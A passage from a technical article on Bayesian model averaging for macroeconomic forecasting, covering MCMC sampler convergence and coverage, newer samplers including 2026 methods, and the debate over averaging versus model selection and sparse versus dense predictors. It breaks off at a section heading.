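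The estimate can be far too high if both chains miss the same models. In the example above, if a group that neither chain reached held another 120 units, the true coverage would be 45 percent instead of 90. If the two chains get stuck in different groups, the long chain rarely visits a listed model, so f is close to zero and the estimated coverage drops sharply. That estimate is too low, but it is a useful sign that the chains are stuck, and it is more likely to appear if they start from very different models.

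Full coverage also requires a very long run. In Eklund's design with correlated predictors, the chain that could swap predictors needed 1,235 steps on average to find models that together accounted for half of the probability. Reaching 99 percent took 96,238 steps, almost three times the number of models in the space.

### Do these errors matter for the forecast?

Sampling error usually distorts the averaged forecast less than it distorts the inclusion probabilities, as is also true of a stuck chain. When a forecaster weights models by visit frequency, the forecast's sampling error is the standard deviation of the models' forecasts multiplied by √(τ/N). In the earlier worked example, the models' growth forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points. With τ = 500, a run of 10,000 steps adds a random error of about 0.08 points, and a run of five million adds less than 0.004. The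 forecast's total standard deviation was 1.97 points, so even the shorter run would raise the expected RMSE by less than 0.1 percent.

Groen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The typical inefficiency factor was about 29 for inclusion indicators, but only 1.1 to 1.4 for the predictive densities, the probability distributions of future inflation. This may be partly because the simulation draws new coefficients and variances as well as new predictors, which makes successive forecasts less alike. Replacing one predictor with a close substitute also changes the forecast very little.

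Unvisited models also have a limited effect if coverage is high. If coverage is 92 percent and the unvisited models would on average forecast growth half a point higher than the visited ones, leaving them out lowers the averaged forecast by 0.04 points. The effect is larger if an entire group of models is missing and its forecast is very different.

Model selection is more sensitive to run length. With τ = 500 and 10,000 steps, a predictor whose true inclusion probability is 0.6 gets an estimate below 0.5 in nearly one run in five. The median probability model then leaves the predictor out, and the forecast can jump. Choosing the most probable model depends less on visit counts, because the forecaster can compare the exact product of marginal likelihood and prior probability for each model visited, but the chain has to visit the best model at least once.

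These differences affect how much computing a forecasting test needs. Eklund and Karlsson's three datasets cover 120 months, 80 quarters and 20 quarters of forecasts, each at two horizons, and the 80-quarter dataset has two outcomes. Running a new chain for every case would take about 600 runs and three billion steps, not counting the factor versions. At the fastest speed Eklund measured for 100 candidates, one mid-2000s desktop computer would need about eight days. Groen and colleagues had to rerun their sampler for each quarter from 1980 to 2011, and they cite this as one reason to limit each run to 24,000 draws.

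The runs do not depend on one another, so a forecaster can split them across several processors. The forecaster can also shorten the burn-in by starting each chain from the top model at the previous forecast origin, because one more quarter of data usually changes the posterior only slightly. But a chain that was stuck at one origin may then stay stuck at the next, so at least some origins need a fresh start.

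### A practical procedure

The following steps suit a linear regression with a closed-form marginal likelihood. The numerical thresholds are rules of thumb.

1. With about 20 candidates or fewer, evaluate every model and skip the chain. At the speed of Eklund's exact calculation, a million models take about six seconds, and each extra candidate doubles the time.
2. With more candidates, choose one forecast origin and run at least four trial chains of 500,000 steps. Start them from the empty model, a large random model, a small random model, and a model without the leading predictors from the first chain.
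3. Discard the first tenth of each chain. Compare the forecasts, the top models and the inclusion probabilities, both for single predictors and for groups of similar series. If the chains disagree about single series but agree about the group and the forecast, the problem is mainly one of interpretation. If their forecasts differ by more than sampling error can explain, add swap moves or use a faster sampler before trying a longer burn-in.
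4. Calculate τ for the forecast and for the predictors of interest, then choose the run length. A standard error of s for an inclusion probability requires p(1 − p)τ/s² kept steps. With p = 0.5, τ = 500 and s = 0.01, that is 1.25 million. If only the averaged forecast matters, replace p(1 − p) with the variance of the models' forecasts. In the growth example, about 150,000 steps give a standard error of 0.02 percentage points.
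5. Run the main chain, using one of the trial chains to estimate coverage. If coverage is above about 90 percent, use renormalised probabilities and include the models found by every chain. If it is much lower, use visit frequencies for averaging. To select the top model, compare exact products across all the chains in either case.
6. At the other forecast origins, use the run length from step 4, with one chain from the previous top model and another from a new starting point. Repeat the full set of checks at a few origins, including one just after a recession, when the leading predictors are most likely to have changed.
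7. Report the number of steps, what counts as a step, the burn-in, the starting models, the number of different models visited, the estimated coverage and the largest difference between the chains' forecasts.

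## Which newer algorithms search large model spaces faster?

MC3 picks predictors at random, so in a large panel it spends most of its computing time on additions it then rejects. Newer methods search more efficiently. Most still sample from the exact posterior distribution in the long run. Others approximate it, and the approximation can be poor when predictors are correlated.

### Learning which predictors to propose

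As a chain runs, it builds a record of which predictors are worth trying. *Adaptive MC^3 and Gibbs algorithms for Bayesian Model Averaging* (2013) uses that record to set the probability of picking each predictor, mixed with a uniform probability with weight 1/K, where K is the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the chain still tries each predictor at least once every 10,000 steps on average, but that is rare enough that it can miss a series that is useful only alongside another.

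Griffin, Łatuszyński and Steel (2017), in *In Search of Lost (Mixing) Time*, also change many predictors in one step. Each predictor j has a probability Aⱼ that the sampler proposes adding it when it is out of the model, and a probability Dⱼ that the sampler proposes dropping it when it is in. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Toss a separately weighted coin for each predictor to decide whether to propose changing its status.
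2. Accept or reject the whole set of changes with the Metropolis–Hastings rule.
3. If the acceptance probability was high, raise the probabilities that produced these changes, so that later moves are bolder. If it was very low, reduce them. In between, correct the balance between Aⱼ and Dⱼ.
4. Repeat, making smaller adjustments as the run goes on.

If the inclusion of one predictor told us nothing about the inclusion of any other, the best values would be

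Aⱼ = min{1, πⱼ/(1 − πⱼ)} and Dⱼ = min{1, (1 − πⱼ)/πⱼ}

where πⱼ is the posterior inclusion probability. For a predictor with πⱼ = 0.1, Aⱼ is 1/9 and Dⱼ is 1. The sampler would then accept every proposal. With five predictors at πⱼ = 0.5 and 95 at 0.02, it would change 8.8 predictors per step on average, while MC3 changes at most two.

The sampler has to make smaller moves when predictors are correlated. Suppose a good model needs exactly one of three almost identical price indexes, so that each has an inclusion probability of one third. With the values above, half of all proposals would leave the model with none of the indexes or with two. If the panel had ten such groups, only about one proposal in 1,000 would keep exactly one index from each group.

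Griffin and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 10,000 times on simulated data. Their algorithm relies on most predictors being nearly unrelated in the posterior, which they expect when there are thousands of candidates and few observations. In a macroeconomic panel, most series have close substitutes, so the gain is likely to be much smaller. Their test on a real dataset with 100 collinear predictors, where the algorithm still worked efficiently, is a better guide for macroeconomic use than the simulated result.

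### Scoring the possible moves first

An informed sampler calculates how much each possible change to the model would raise or lower the posterior probability, then proposes the better changes more often. Suppose adding one missing predictor would multiply the probability by 1,000, while each of the other 99 possible changes would divide it by ten. A sampler that picks changes uniformly at random proposes adding that predictor once in 100 steps on average, while one that picks them in proportion to these ratios proposes it 99 percent of the time.

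However, the Metropolis–Hastings rule also accounts for the chance of proposing the reverse move, which is about one in 10,000 here, so the chain would accept the excellent addition only about one time in ten. The sampler in *Dimension-free Mixing for High-dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection* (2021) avoids this by limiting how large or small the proposal weights can be. With limits of 0.1 and 100 in this example, the chain would propose the addition 91 percent of the time and always accept it.

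Zanella and Roberts (2018), in *Scalable Importance Tempering and Bayesian Variable Selection*, modify Gibbs sampling instead. Their tempered sampler deliberately visits poor models too often and then corrects for it:

1. For each predictor, calculate f, the probability of its current status (in or out) given the rest of the model. Also calculate g, a flattened version of f that is closer to one half.
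2. Pick a predictor with probability proportional to g/f. This favours predictors whose current status looks wrong.
3. Draw its new status from the flattened probabilities.
4. Average g/f over all predictors at the new model, and give the model a weight of one divided by that average. Use these weights in the forecast and the inclusion probabilities.

In the earlier example with predictors A and B, suppose g is halfway between f and one half. The empty model has a posterior probability of 0.03, but the tempered chain spends 12 percent of its steps there. Weighting each of those visits by 0.24 brings the estimate back to 0.03. The extra visits help the chain cross poor models that separate two groups of good ones.

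With this choice of g, no visit can have a weight above 2, so a few visits cannot dominate the results. Zanella and Roberts also prove that their sampler is at most a constant factor less efficient than ordinary Gibbs sampling, and they set this factor to 2 in their simulations. In the best cases, their sampler is orders of magnitude more efficient. They analysed more than 10,000 predictors in under two minutes on a desktop computer.

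Each informed or tempered step takes more computation than a blind one, because the sampler has to score every predictor before it moves. *Adaptive random neighbourhood informed Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2021) describes a sampler that reduces this computation by scoring only a randomly chosen neighbourhood of models, which it adapts as the chain runs. Jankowiak's *Bayesian Variable Selection in a Million Dimensions* describes a sampler whose computation per step rises less than proportionally with the number of predictors. Comparisons of these methods should use computing time rather than the number of steps, because the computation per step differs between them.

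### Never drawing the same model twice

In the example with A and B, MC3 stayed put on 62 percent of its steps from the model with A alone. When the marginal likelihood has a closed form, the forecaster learns nothing new about that model from those repeat visits. In 2011 Merlise Clyde, Joyee Ghosh and Michael Littman published Bayesian adaptive sampling, which draws models without replacement.

To draw a model, the algorithm goes through the predictors in order and includes each with a probability close to its estimated inclusion probability. It then removes that model from the pool and rescales the remaining sampling probabilities. As it evaluates more models, it updates the estimated inclusion probabilities.

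With exact inclusion probabilities of 0.67 for A and 0.45 for B, the chance that the first draw is the model with only A is 0.37. Once that model is removed, the chance of drawing the model with both predictors rises from 0.30 to 0.48. Four draws cover all four models, and with K predictors, 2^K draws cover the whole model space.

This method is attractive with 20 or 25 candidate predictors, but with 100 it reaches only a tiny part of the model space. Renormalising over the models it has drawn can then bias inclusion probabilities, as in the housing permits example.

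### What does the theory of mixing times show?

The mixing time is the number of steps a chain needs, from the worst starting model, to come within a chosen distance of the posterior distribution. In *On the Computational Complexity of High-Dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection*, Yang, Wainwright and Jordan (2015) studied a chain that adds, drops and swaps predictors under a g-prior. They proved that its mixing time can grow roughly in proportion to the number of candidate predictors, K, apart from a logarithmic factor. At that rate, going from 100 to 200 candidates squares the number of models but only slightly more than doubles the number of steps.

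The proof follows the logic of stepwise regression. From any model the prior allows, a series of sensible additions, deletions and swaps leads to the true model. This requires several assumptions:

- The data come from a linear regression with independent normal errors. A few predictors have effects large enough to detect, and the rest have little or no effect.
- The prior multiplies a model's probability by a power of 1/K for each predictor it contains.
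- The prior rules out models above a maximum size.
- No small group of predictors comes too close to reproducing another.

The size limit is easy to impose, and omitting it can slow computation. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the chain mixes slowly because the prior allows very large models, even though the posterior concentrates on the true model.

Macroeconomic data may break most of the other assumptions. GDP growth could depend slightly on dozens of series, and errors in forecasts several quarters ahead overlap. The last assumption fails when different groups of series add up to the same total, as in the earlier employment example. The required model prior is the "complexity" prior, which had the worst overall scores in Porwal and Raftery's comparison.

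*Dimension-free Mixing for High-dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection* shows that, under the assumptions used by Yang and colleagues, its informed sampler has a mixing time that does not depend on K, the number of candidate predictors. Its computing time still depends on K because the sampler has more possible moves to score at each step when the panel is larger. A forecaster cannot determine from either result how many steps a particular panel needs.

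### New exact samplers from 2026

Chung (2026), in *A Symmetric Random Scan Collapsed Gibbs Sampler for Fully Bayesian Variable Selection*, aims at problems with so many predictors that a full Gibbs pass is too expensive. "Collapsed" means that the sampler integrates out the regression coefficients when it decides which predictors to include. It works in four steps:

1. Before the run, calculate each predictor's absolute correlation with the outcome. Base 90 percent of the selection probability on these correlations and spread the other 10 percent evenly.
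2. At each iteration, draw a small set of predictors using these probabilities.
3. Include or exclude each one according to its exact conditional probability.
4. Update the coefficients, the variances and the overall inclusion probability.

The selection probabilities don't change during the run or depend on the chain's current model, so the sampler targets the exact posterior without a correction.

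Chung simulated datasets with 500 observations and either 10,000 or 100,000 predictors, of which ten mattered. The sampler found all ten every time, in about 3.5 minutes for the smaller problem and 60 to 75 minutes for the larger. The task was fairly easy because the ten predictors explained 75 to 88 percent of the outcome's variance, by Chung's formula, far more than a forecaster could expect for GDP growth. Chung did not time any rival sampler. The clearest gain is in memory, since the method needs about 400 megabytes for 100,000 predictors, compared with 80 gigabytes for a full pass that stores every cross-product.

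In a real dataset with 4,088 genes and 71 observations, related predictors shared probability. Three genes from the same functional group had inclusion probabilities of 0.38, 0.30 and 0.16, so the median probability model would leave out all three. Chung proposes adding up all the inclusion probabilities and keeping that number of top-ranked predictors. This rule kept all three genes, but in the simulations it also added about three useless predictors to the ten real ones.

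Van den Bergh and colleagues propose an alternative to reversible jump that holds excluded coefficients at exactly zero. They call it a mixture of mutually singular distributions. To add a predictor, the sampler draws a coefficient near zero from a normal distribution whose spread it tuned during the burn-in. To drop one, it sets the coefficient to zero. In either case, it then accepts or rejects the change and updates the remaining coefficients. The reversible jump sampler also adjusts the existing coefficients when it adds a predictor, and it uses a regression on all the candidates to choose a sensible value for the new coefficient.

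The table shows how many effectively independent draws per second each sampler produced for some of the inclusion indicators in the ten-predictor diabetes data.

| Predictor | Exact inclusion probability | Mutually singular mixtures | Reversible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.08 | 47,342 | 7,075 |
| Blood pressure | 1.00 | 13,311 | 6,012 |
| Blood measurement S1 | 0.66 | 1,357 | 1,759 |
| Blood measurement S2 | 0.45 | 1,423 | 2,029 |
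| Blood measurement S3 | 0.52 | 927 | 924 |

Van den Bergh and colleagues found that the mixtures were faster for six of the nine indicators they could compare. The speed advantage was largest for predictors that clearly did or did not belong in the model. For S1, S2 and S3, whose inclusion was uncertain, the mixtures were slower or about as fast.

More complicated models were much slower. In a logistic regression on memory tests, with nine candidate effects and separate terms for each person and word, the slowest indicator gave 0.05 effective draws per second, so 1,000 effective draws would take more than five hours. A forecasting model that combines stochastic volatility with a hundred predictors would probably run more slowly than the speeds in the table.

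### Replacing the chain with an approximation

Variational inference chooses a simple family of probability distributions and adjusts its parameters until it resembles the posterior. Mai, Quiroz and Tran (2026), in *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces*, approximate the posterior over models with K independent coin tosses, one for each predictor. They first integrate out the coefficients and the other parameters, then proceed as follows:

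1. Draw 300 models by tossing the coins.
2. Weight each model by its exact prior times marginal likelihood, divided by the probability that the coins would produce it.
3. Use these weights to adjust the coins' probabilities, and repeat until the fit stops improving.
4. If needed, draw a larger set of models from the final coins and reweight them in the same way.

An approximation that treats each predictor's inclusion as independent cannot represent a choice between substitutes. Suppose that either of the two almost identical measures of industrial production is equally probable alone, both together are a tenth as probable, and a model with neither has almost no probability. Each measure then has a true inclusion probability of 0.52. Standard variational inference, which does not use the importance weights, would give about 1.00 for one measure and 0.09 for the other. These inclusion probabilities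 would be badly wrong, but the forecast would hardly change.

Setting both coins to the correct 0.52 causes a different error. About 23 percent of the draws would include neither measure and 27 percent would include both, when the true probabilities are about 0 and 5 percent. A forecast averaged over these draws would therefore use no measure of industrial production in almost a quarter of the models. Accurate inclusion probabilities do not guarantee accurate model probabilities or a good forecast.

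Reweighting can correct this if the draws include enough good models. Mai and colleagues simulated data with 1,000 predictors and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring ones. After reweighting, 5,000 draws from standard variational inference were equivalent to about 11 independent draws, compared with 121 to 230 for the four versions of the new method. On the 4,088-gene dataset that Chung also used, the new versions' figures were only 26 to 33.

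The new method improved on standard variational inference. With 1,000 predictors, its inclusion probabilities were closer to those from a Gibbs sampler run for 100,000 iterations. With 5,000 predictors, it took 41 to 87 seconds instead of 175 and was better at separating useful predictors from useless ones. These times exclude tuning, which for some versions meant trying 20 combinations of settings.

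Mai and colleagues did not report how long the Gibbs sampler took, so their results do not show how much time the approximation saves over an exact method. They prove that the approximation's inclusion probabilities approach the exact ones as the number of draws per step increases, provided the optimisation finds the best solution. However, halving the error bound takes 16 times as many draws.

### How much carries over to macroeconomic panels?

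None of the three 2026 papers tested its method on macroeconomic data. Chung used simulated and genetic data, van den Bergh and colleagues used medical and psychological data, and Mai and colleagues used simulated data, body measurements and genetic data. Genetic datasets typically have thousands of candidate predictors and few observations. Steel notes that in economics the observations usually outnumber the predictors, and even FRED-QD, with about as many series as quarters, has far fewer predictors per observation than a typical genetic dataset.

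Chung's memory saving is irrelevant here because storing every cross-product for 248 series takes only about half a megabyte. Choosing predictors by their correlation with the outcome also helps less when most series rise and fall with the business cycle. If those correlations range from 0.1 to 0.5, the sampler tries the most favoured series less than five times as often as the least favoured.

For regressions with a closed-form marginal likelihood, a sampler can usually run enough steps quickly. By Eklund's timings, five million steps with 100 candidates take less than 20 minutes. Moving between groups of correlated predictors is harder, so the tempered and adaptive samplers are the most promising for macroeconomic panels. A forecaster can test them against MC3 with swaps by giving each sampler the same computing time at a few forecast origins, then checking whether their separate runs agree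 more closely on the forecasts and on the inclusion of groups of similar series.

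## Why should averaging forecast better than choosing one model?

If a forecaster's prior and model space are right, averaging the models' forecasts gives the lowest possible expected squared error, and averaging their forecast distributions gives the highest possible expected log score. But both expectations use the forecaster's own probabilities, so neither result guarantees that averaging will do better on actual inflation or GDP data.

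### The two proofs

Let f̄ be the averaged forecast, which is also the mean of the outcome y once the forecaster allows for not knowing the model. For any other forecast f,

E[(y − f)² | data] = Var(y | data) + (f − f̄)²

The cross term, 2(f̄ − f) × E[y − f̄ | data], is zero because f̄ is the mean of y given the data. The variance does not depend on f, so f = f̄ minimizes the expected squared error. Forecasting from model j alone raises that error by [f(j) − f̄]².

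For the log score, let p̄(y) be the averaged density, Σ p(j) pⱼ(y), and let q(y) be any other density. The logarithm is a concave function, so Jensen's inequality gives

E[ln q(y) − ln p̄(y) | data] = ∫ p̄ ln(q/p̄) dy ≤ ln ∫ p̄ × (q/p̄) dy = ln 1 = 0

The predicted gains from averaging can be small. In the worked example with predictors A and B, the averaged growth forecast was 2.30 percent and the top model's was 2.6. Selecting the top model instead of averaging adds 0.09 to an expected squared error of 3.88, which raises the expected RMSE by about 1.2 percent. If both distributions are treated as normal, selection also lowers the expected log score by about 0.012 per forecast. Over 100 similar quarters, averaging would gain about 1.2 log points, but the standard deviation of that gain would be about 1.6, so a forecasting test of ordinary length could easily favour selection even if the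 theory held exactly.

### Whose expectation is it?

In the example, the top model contains only A and has a posterior probability of 0.52. If that model is true, selecting it beats averaging. Averaging still has the lower expected error overall because it adds less error when another model is true. For example, if the model with only B is true, its forecast of 1.8 is the correct mean. Selecting the model with only A then adds 0.64 to the expected squared error, while averaging adds 0.25.

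This argument depends on the probabilities 0.52, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.03. If true expected growth is above 2.45 percent, halfway between the top model's forecast and the average, the top model forecasts better, whatever the posterior probabilities were. A poor prior, a missing predictor or a change in the economy could cause this.

Steel notes that the log-score result assumes that the averaged distribution itself generates the data. Min and Zellner's result for squared error needs an exhaustive set of models, and Francis Diebold warned in 1991 that averaging may forecast poorly in large samples when the true model is missing from the set. The statistician Edward George answered a different criticism, that averaging cannot beat the correct model, by pointing out that a forecaster who is unsure which model is correct cannot simply choose to use it.

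### What does selection lose?

Selection discards the evidence for every model except one. Steel gives an example from UK inflation between 1865 and 1991. The economist David Hendry selected a single model by starting with a general equation and removing terms. Other researchers later applied a form of Bayesian averaging to the same problem and found that his model had a posterior probability below 0.1, although it contained every variable with a very high inclusion probability. The most probable model had only 0.2, so selecting either one would ignore most of the probability.

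Selection also makes intervals too narrow. In the growth example, the top model's 90 percent interval for expected growth runs from about 2.2 to 3.0 percent. Averaging over all the models gives a probability of only about 60 percent that expected growth lies in that range. On average, intervals from the averaged distribution cover the outcome at least as often as their stated rate, but this too assumes that the data come from that distribution.

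The loss from choosing one model instead of averaging is small when that model has nearly all the probability. If the top model has a probability of 0.95 and the others forecast growth half a percentage point higher, its forecast is only 0.025 points below the average. The loss is also small when the leading models make similar forecasts because their predictors are close substitutes.

### What happens as data accumulate?

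A model's marginal likelihood is the product of the probability densities it gave to each outcome in turn, using only earlier data:

p(data | M) = p(y₁ | M) × p(y₂ | y₁, M) × … × p(y(T) | y₁, …, y(T−1), M)

The logarithm of a model's marginal likelihood is therefore its total log score over the sample. If one model scores better by an average of d per period, the expected log odds in its favour grow like d × T over T periods, so the odds grow exponentially. With the R² values of models A and B in the earlier example, A would be about 38 times as probable as B after 660 months.

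If the model space includes the true model and the prior is suitable, the true model's posterior probability approaches one as the sample grows. The g-prior with c = T is suitable in this sense. With c = K², the penalty for an extra predictor does not grow with the sample, so models that add useless predictors to the true one keep some posterior probability.

Probability also concentrates when every model is wrong. Steel describes results showing that, under certain conditions, g-priors then lead to selection of the model closest to the truth. That model can still forecast worse than a combination. Suppose growth is the sum of two unrelated predictors and an error, each with a variance of 1, but the forecaster considers only two models, each with one of the predictors. Each model has an expected squared error of 2, while the simple average of their forecasts has an error of 1.5.

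Bayesian model averaging will usually not produce that simple average. After 200 quarters, the log odds between these two equally good models have a standard deviation of about 12, so in roughly 70 percent of samples one of them has more than 99 percent of the posterior probability. Which one it is depends on chance. In those samples, averaging is practically the same as selecting one model, and the model's high posterior probability is not evidence that it is true.

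A forecaster could fix the problem in this example by adding the model with both predictors. That is harder when the problem is a nonlinear relationship or an unmeasured influence, and some forecasters instead choose the weights by other methods.

### Which single model is best?

When a forecaster has to use one model, the best choice is the one whose forecasts are closest to the model average. A model's posterior probability can be a poor guide to this choice. Suppose three models forecast growth of 1, 2 and 3 percent and have posterior probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. The probability-weighted average is 1.95 percent, so the second model gives the best single forecast even though it is the least probable.

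Barbieri and Berger's result on the median probability model has a short proof when predictors are uncorrelated. With a g-prior and a fixed c, the estimated coefficient bᵢ on predictor i is then the same in every model that contains it. The averaged forecast uses the coefficient πᵢbᵢ, where πᵢ is the predictor's posterior inclusion probability. Let vᵢ be the predictor's variance, and let zᵢ be 1 if the chosen model contains the predictor and 0 if it does not. The expected squared distance between the chosen model's forecast and the average is

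Σ vᵢ bᵢ² (zᵢ − πᵢ)²

The forecaster can minimise each term separately. Including a predictor with πᵢ = 0.6 adds 0.16vᵢbᵢ² to the sum, while leaving it out adds 0.36vᵢbᵢ². The best model therefore contains the predictors with inclusion probabilities of at least one half.

The proof assumes that the predictors are uncorrelated, both in the sample and in the future, and that the prior is one under which adding one predictor does not change another's estimated coefficient. Barbieri and Berger call these restrictions "fairly severe". They also prove a version that allows correlated predictors when the models are nested, meaning that each model adds one term to the last, such as another lag in an autoregression. If autoregressions with one, two, three and four lags have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the most probable model has one lag. The second lag has an inclusion probability of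 0.60 and the third has 0.35, so the median probability model has two lags.

Ritei Shibata showed in 1983 that BIC eventually predicts worse than Akaike's information criterion, which has a lighter penalty, when the true curve is not one of the candidate polynomials. Many readers concluded that Bayesian selection fails when the true model is missing. Barbieri and Berger reply that BIC at best finds the most probable model, whereas the best single model for prediction among nested models like these is the median probability model.

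The theorem makes less practical difference to choosing among subsets of predictors than it seems. If the predictors are uncorrelated and the error variance is known, the top model also contains exactly the predictors with inclusion probabilities above one half, so the two models should usually agree in regressions on factors, such as Koop and Potter's. They are more likely to differ when predictors are correlated, but the proof does not apply in that case.

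Barbieri and colleagues solve one correlated case exactly. If some predictors are copies of one another and the rest are uncorrelated, the best model under a g-prior includes one of the copies whenever the probability that at least one of them belongs in the model is above one half. In the earlier price-index example, the forecaster should therefore include one of the three indexes.

### Do macroeconomic data point to one small model?

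The choice between averaging and selection would hardly matter if the data clearly favoured one model with a few predictors. In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017) tested whether economic data are "sparse" in this sense or "dense", with many predictors that each have a small effect.

They needed a prior that did not settle the question in advance. A method that can only include or exclude predictors, without shrinking their coefficients, has to choose small models to avoid overfitting. Their prior has separate settings for selection and shrinkage. After they scale every predictor to have a variance of 1, each coefficient is

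- zero, with probability 1 − q
- a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²γ², with probability q.

Here q is the inclusion probability and γ controls shrinkage, with a smaller γ pulling coefficients closer to zero. The data determine both. The prior on q is uniform between 0 and 1, and so is the prior on the share of variance that the K predictors explain:

R² = qKγ²/(qKγ² + 1)

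For a given R², a larger model therefore gets more shrinkage automatically, which a g-prior with a single fixed c cannot provide.

The study used six datasets.

| Dataset | Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations | Most likely q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro 1 | Monthly growth in US industrial production | 130 | 659 | 0.23 |
| Macro 2 | Economic growth across countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 | At or near 1 |
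| Finance 1 | US stock returns above the Treasury bill rate | 16 | 68 | 1, but almost any value fits |
| Finance 2 | Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | 1.4 million | Between the extremes |
| Micro 1 | Murder rates in US states | 285 | 576 | Close to 0 |
| Micro 2 | US court rulings on government seizure of property | 138 | 312 | At or near 1 |

Only the murder-rate data pointed to a very small model. Income squared had an inclusion probability of 0.65, another predictor had about 0.10, and the rest were lower.

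The industrial production data are the closest to an ordinary forecasting problem. A q of 0.23 implies about 30 predictors, but the data did not show which 30. The inclusion probabilities were spread across the panel, and no clear group of series was consistently left out. Giannone and colleagues suggest this is partly because many series carry similar information. When they looked only at very low values of q, a few predictors stood out more clearly. A researcher who decides in advance to use only small models can therefore see a pattern that the data do not support, which Giannone and colleagues call the "illusion of sparsity".

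The method was tested on simulated data with 100 predictors and 200 observations, where 5, 10 or all 100 of the predictors mattered. When the predictors explained 25 or 50 percent of the variance, the estimated q was usually close to its true value. When they explained only 5 percent, the method tended to find too few predictors.

The data can also look dense when only a few predictors are useful. If those few are highly correlated with a large set of useless ones, a combination of the useless ones can stand in for them. This is a serious concern for a panel with dozens of overlapping series. Sparsity also depends on how the forecaster defines the predictors. If growth depends only on the first factor, the model is sparse in factors but dense in the original series.

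### Did the small models forecast worse?

For industrial production, Giannone and colleagues estimated the models on data from 1960 to 1969 and forecast each month of 1970. They repeated the exercise with one more year of data each time, for 45 rounds in all. They compared an average over all models with averages over models with at most five or ten predictors, and with the single most probable models of those sizes.

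The restricted averages were less accurate than the full average in most of the datasets, though the murder-rate data were the main exception. Choosing one small model was typically even less accurate. The lasso, a penalised regression that sets some coefficients to zero, and several other selection methods beat the full average in only a few cases, by small margins.

These results are stronger evidence against small models than against selection in general. Each single model had either at most ten predictors or every candidate, so the tests did not include the top model with no limit on size or the median probability model. For industrial production, where the best size was around 30 predictors, part of the loss probably came from the size limit.

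The study also compared the full average with the model that forecast best in hindsight. For industrial production, the average's mean squared error was 25 percent higher than that model's. No forecaster could have identified that model in advance, and choosing it after seeing the outcomes exaggerates how good it was. The gap is an upper limit on what better selection or weighting could have gained among the models the search visited.

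### Does the prior create the density?

Fava and Lopes (2020) argue in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* that the prior itself pushes the results towards large models. When γ is small, a model that gives a predictor a tiny coefficient fits the data about as well as one that leaves the predictor out, so the data cannot show whether the predictor belongs.

For example, take an uncorrelated predictor with a t-statistic of zero and a prior inclusion probability of one half. Its posterior inclusion probability is 0.09 if the prior variance of its coefficient is 100 times the sampling variance, and 0.41 if the two variances are equal. A predictor with no apparent value can therefore have an inclusion probability of 0.41.

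To test this, Fava and Lopes added two series of random numbers to five of the six datasets. The random series had inclusion probabilities of 0.12 and 0.21 in the industrial production data, not far below the most likely q of 0.23. Their probabilities were 0.56 and 0.55 in the cross-country growth data, and 0.71 and 0.48 in the stock market data. Fava and Lopes drew only one pair for each dataset, so the exact figures could easily differ in another draw.

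They then replaced the normal distribution for nonzero coefficients with a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which makes very large coefficients more likely. Only seven of the 130 candidate predictors for industrial production then had inclusion probabilities above one half. In the court data, the number above one half fell from 106 to 30.

If seven predictors have inclusion probabilities above one half, the median probability model contains those seven, but the expected model size can be much larger. A hundred other predictors with inclusion probabilities of 0.2 would add 20 to it. The median probability model can leave out whole groups of similar series. Giannone and colleagues had also tried a more flexible prior, a mixture of two normal distributions with different variances, and found results similar to their original ones.

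The Student t version also made errors. In a simulation with 68 observations, three useful predictors and 13 useless ones, both versions identified the three useful predictors when the noise was low. When the useful predictors explained about 28 percent of the variance, the normal version gave two useless predictors inclusion probabilities above one half. The Student t version avoided that mistake but gave one useful predictor a probability below one half.

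Fava and Lopes argue convincingly that inclusion probabilities are a weak basis for saying that a particular series matters. Their criticism weakens the case for averaging much less, because a useless predictor with a tiny coefficient barely changes the forecast, and they did not test whether their prior improved forecasts. They also agree that researchers should not assume sparsity without evidence.

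### When do sparse or dense models forecast better?

In *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, Gruber and Kastner (2022) compared the forecasts from sparse and dense priors. They fitted vector autoregressions, in which each variable depends on past values of itself and all the others, to 21 quarterly US series. They first used data up to the end of 1979 to forecast one quarter ahead, then added a quarter of data and forecast again, repeating this until early 2020.

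Before using any data, they measured how sparse each prior was, on a scale from 0 (all coefficients the same size) to 1 (only one coefficient not zero). The Minnesota prior, a standard choice that shrinks the effects of other variables and distant lags more heavily, scored 0.21. The horseshoe prior, which pulls most coefficients close to zero but leaves a few large, scored 0.89. Sparser priors generally gave sparser results, which supports Fava and Lopes's warning about inferring sparsity from a posterior.

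The table shows some of the total log scores for all 21 series, each at the prior's best number of lags. The benchmark is the Minnesota prior with fixed shrinkage and four lags.

| Prior | Lags | Log score relative to benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe, with separate shrinkage for each lag and for own and other variables | 4 | +54 |
| Minnesota, with shrinkage estimated from the data | 4 | +18 |
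| Minnesota, with fixed shrinkage | 4 | 0 |
| Horseshoe, with one overall level of shrinkage | 3 | −7 |
| Stochastic search variable selection | 2 | −29 |

The gain of 54 is about 0.016 per series per quarter, which is modest for any one forecast. The two horseshoe priors rank first and last in the sparse group, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the ranking. The better one shrinks the coefficients on a variable's own past differently from those on other variables.

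Stochastic search variable selection, the method closest to choosing subsets of predictors, did worst. Its prior variance for an included coefficient was 10,000 times a rough estimate of the sampling variance, so it hardly shrank the coefficients it kept. This lack of shrinkage probably explains some of its poor performance, and the result fits Giannone and colleagues' argument that selection works better when combined with shrinkage.

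The ranking also changed over time. Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the Minnesota prior with estimated shrinkage was very competitive, and among the sparse priors only the better horseshoe prior matched it. Afterwards, the sparse priors with separate shrinkage forecast much better. Gruber and Kastner also averaged over 30 combinations of priors and lag lengths, giving recent forecasts slightly more weight, and the average was almost never worse than any single combination. Between 2010 and 2015, it put nearly all of its weight on one sparse model with two lags. A forecaster who chose one model by its record up to 2007 could easily have picked a dense one, just before the sparse models began to forecast better.

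## What happened when averaging and selection were tested side by side?

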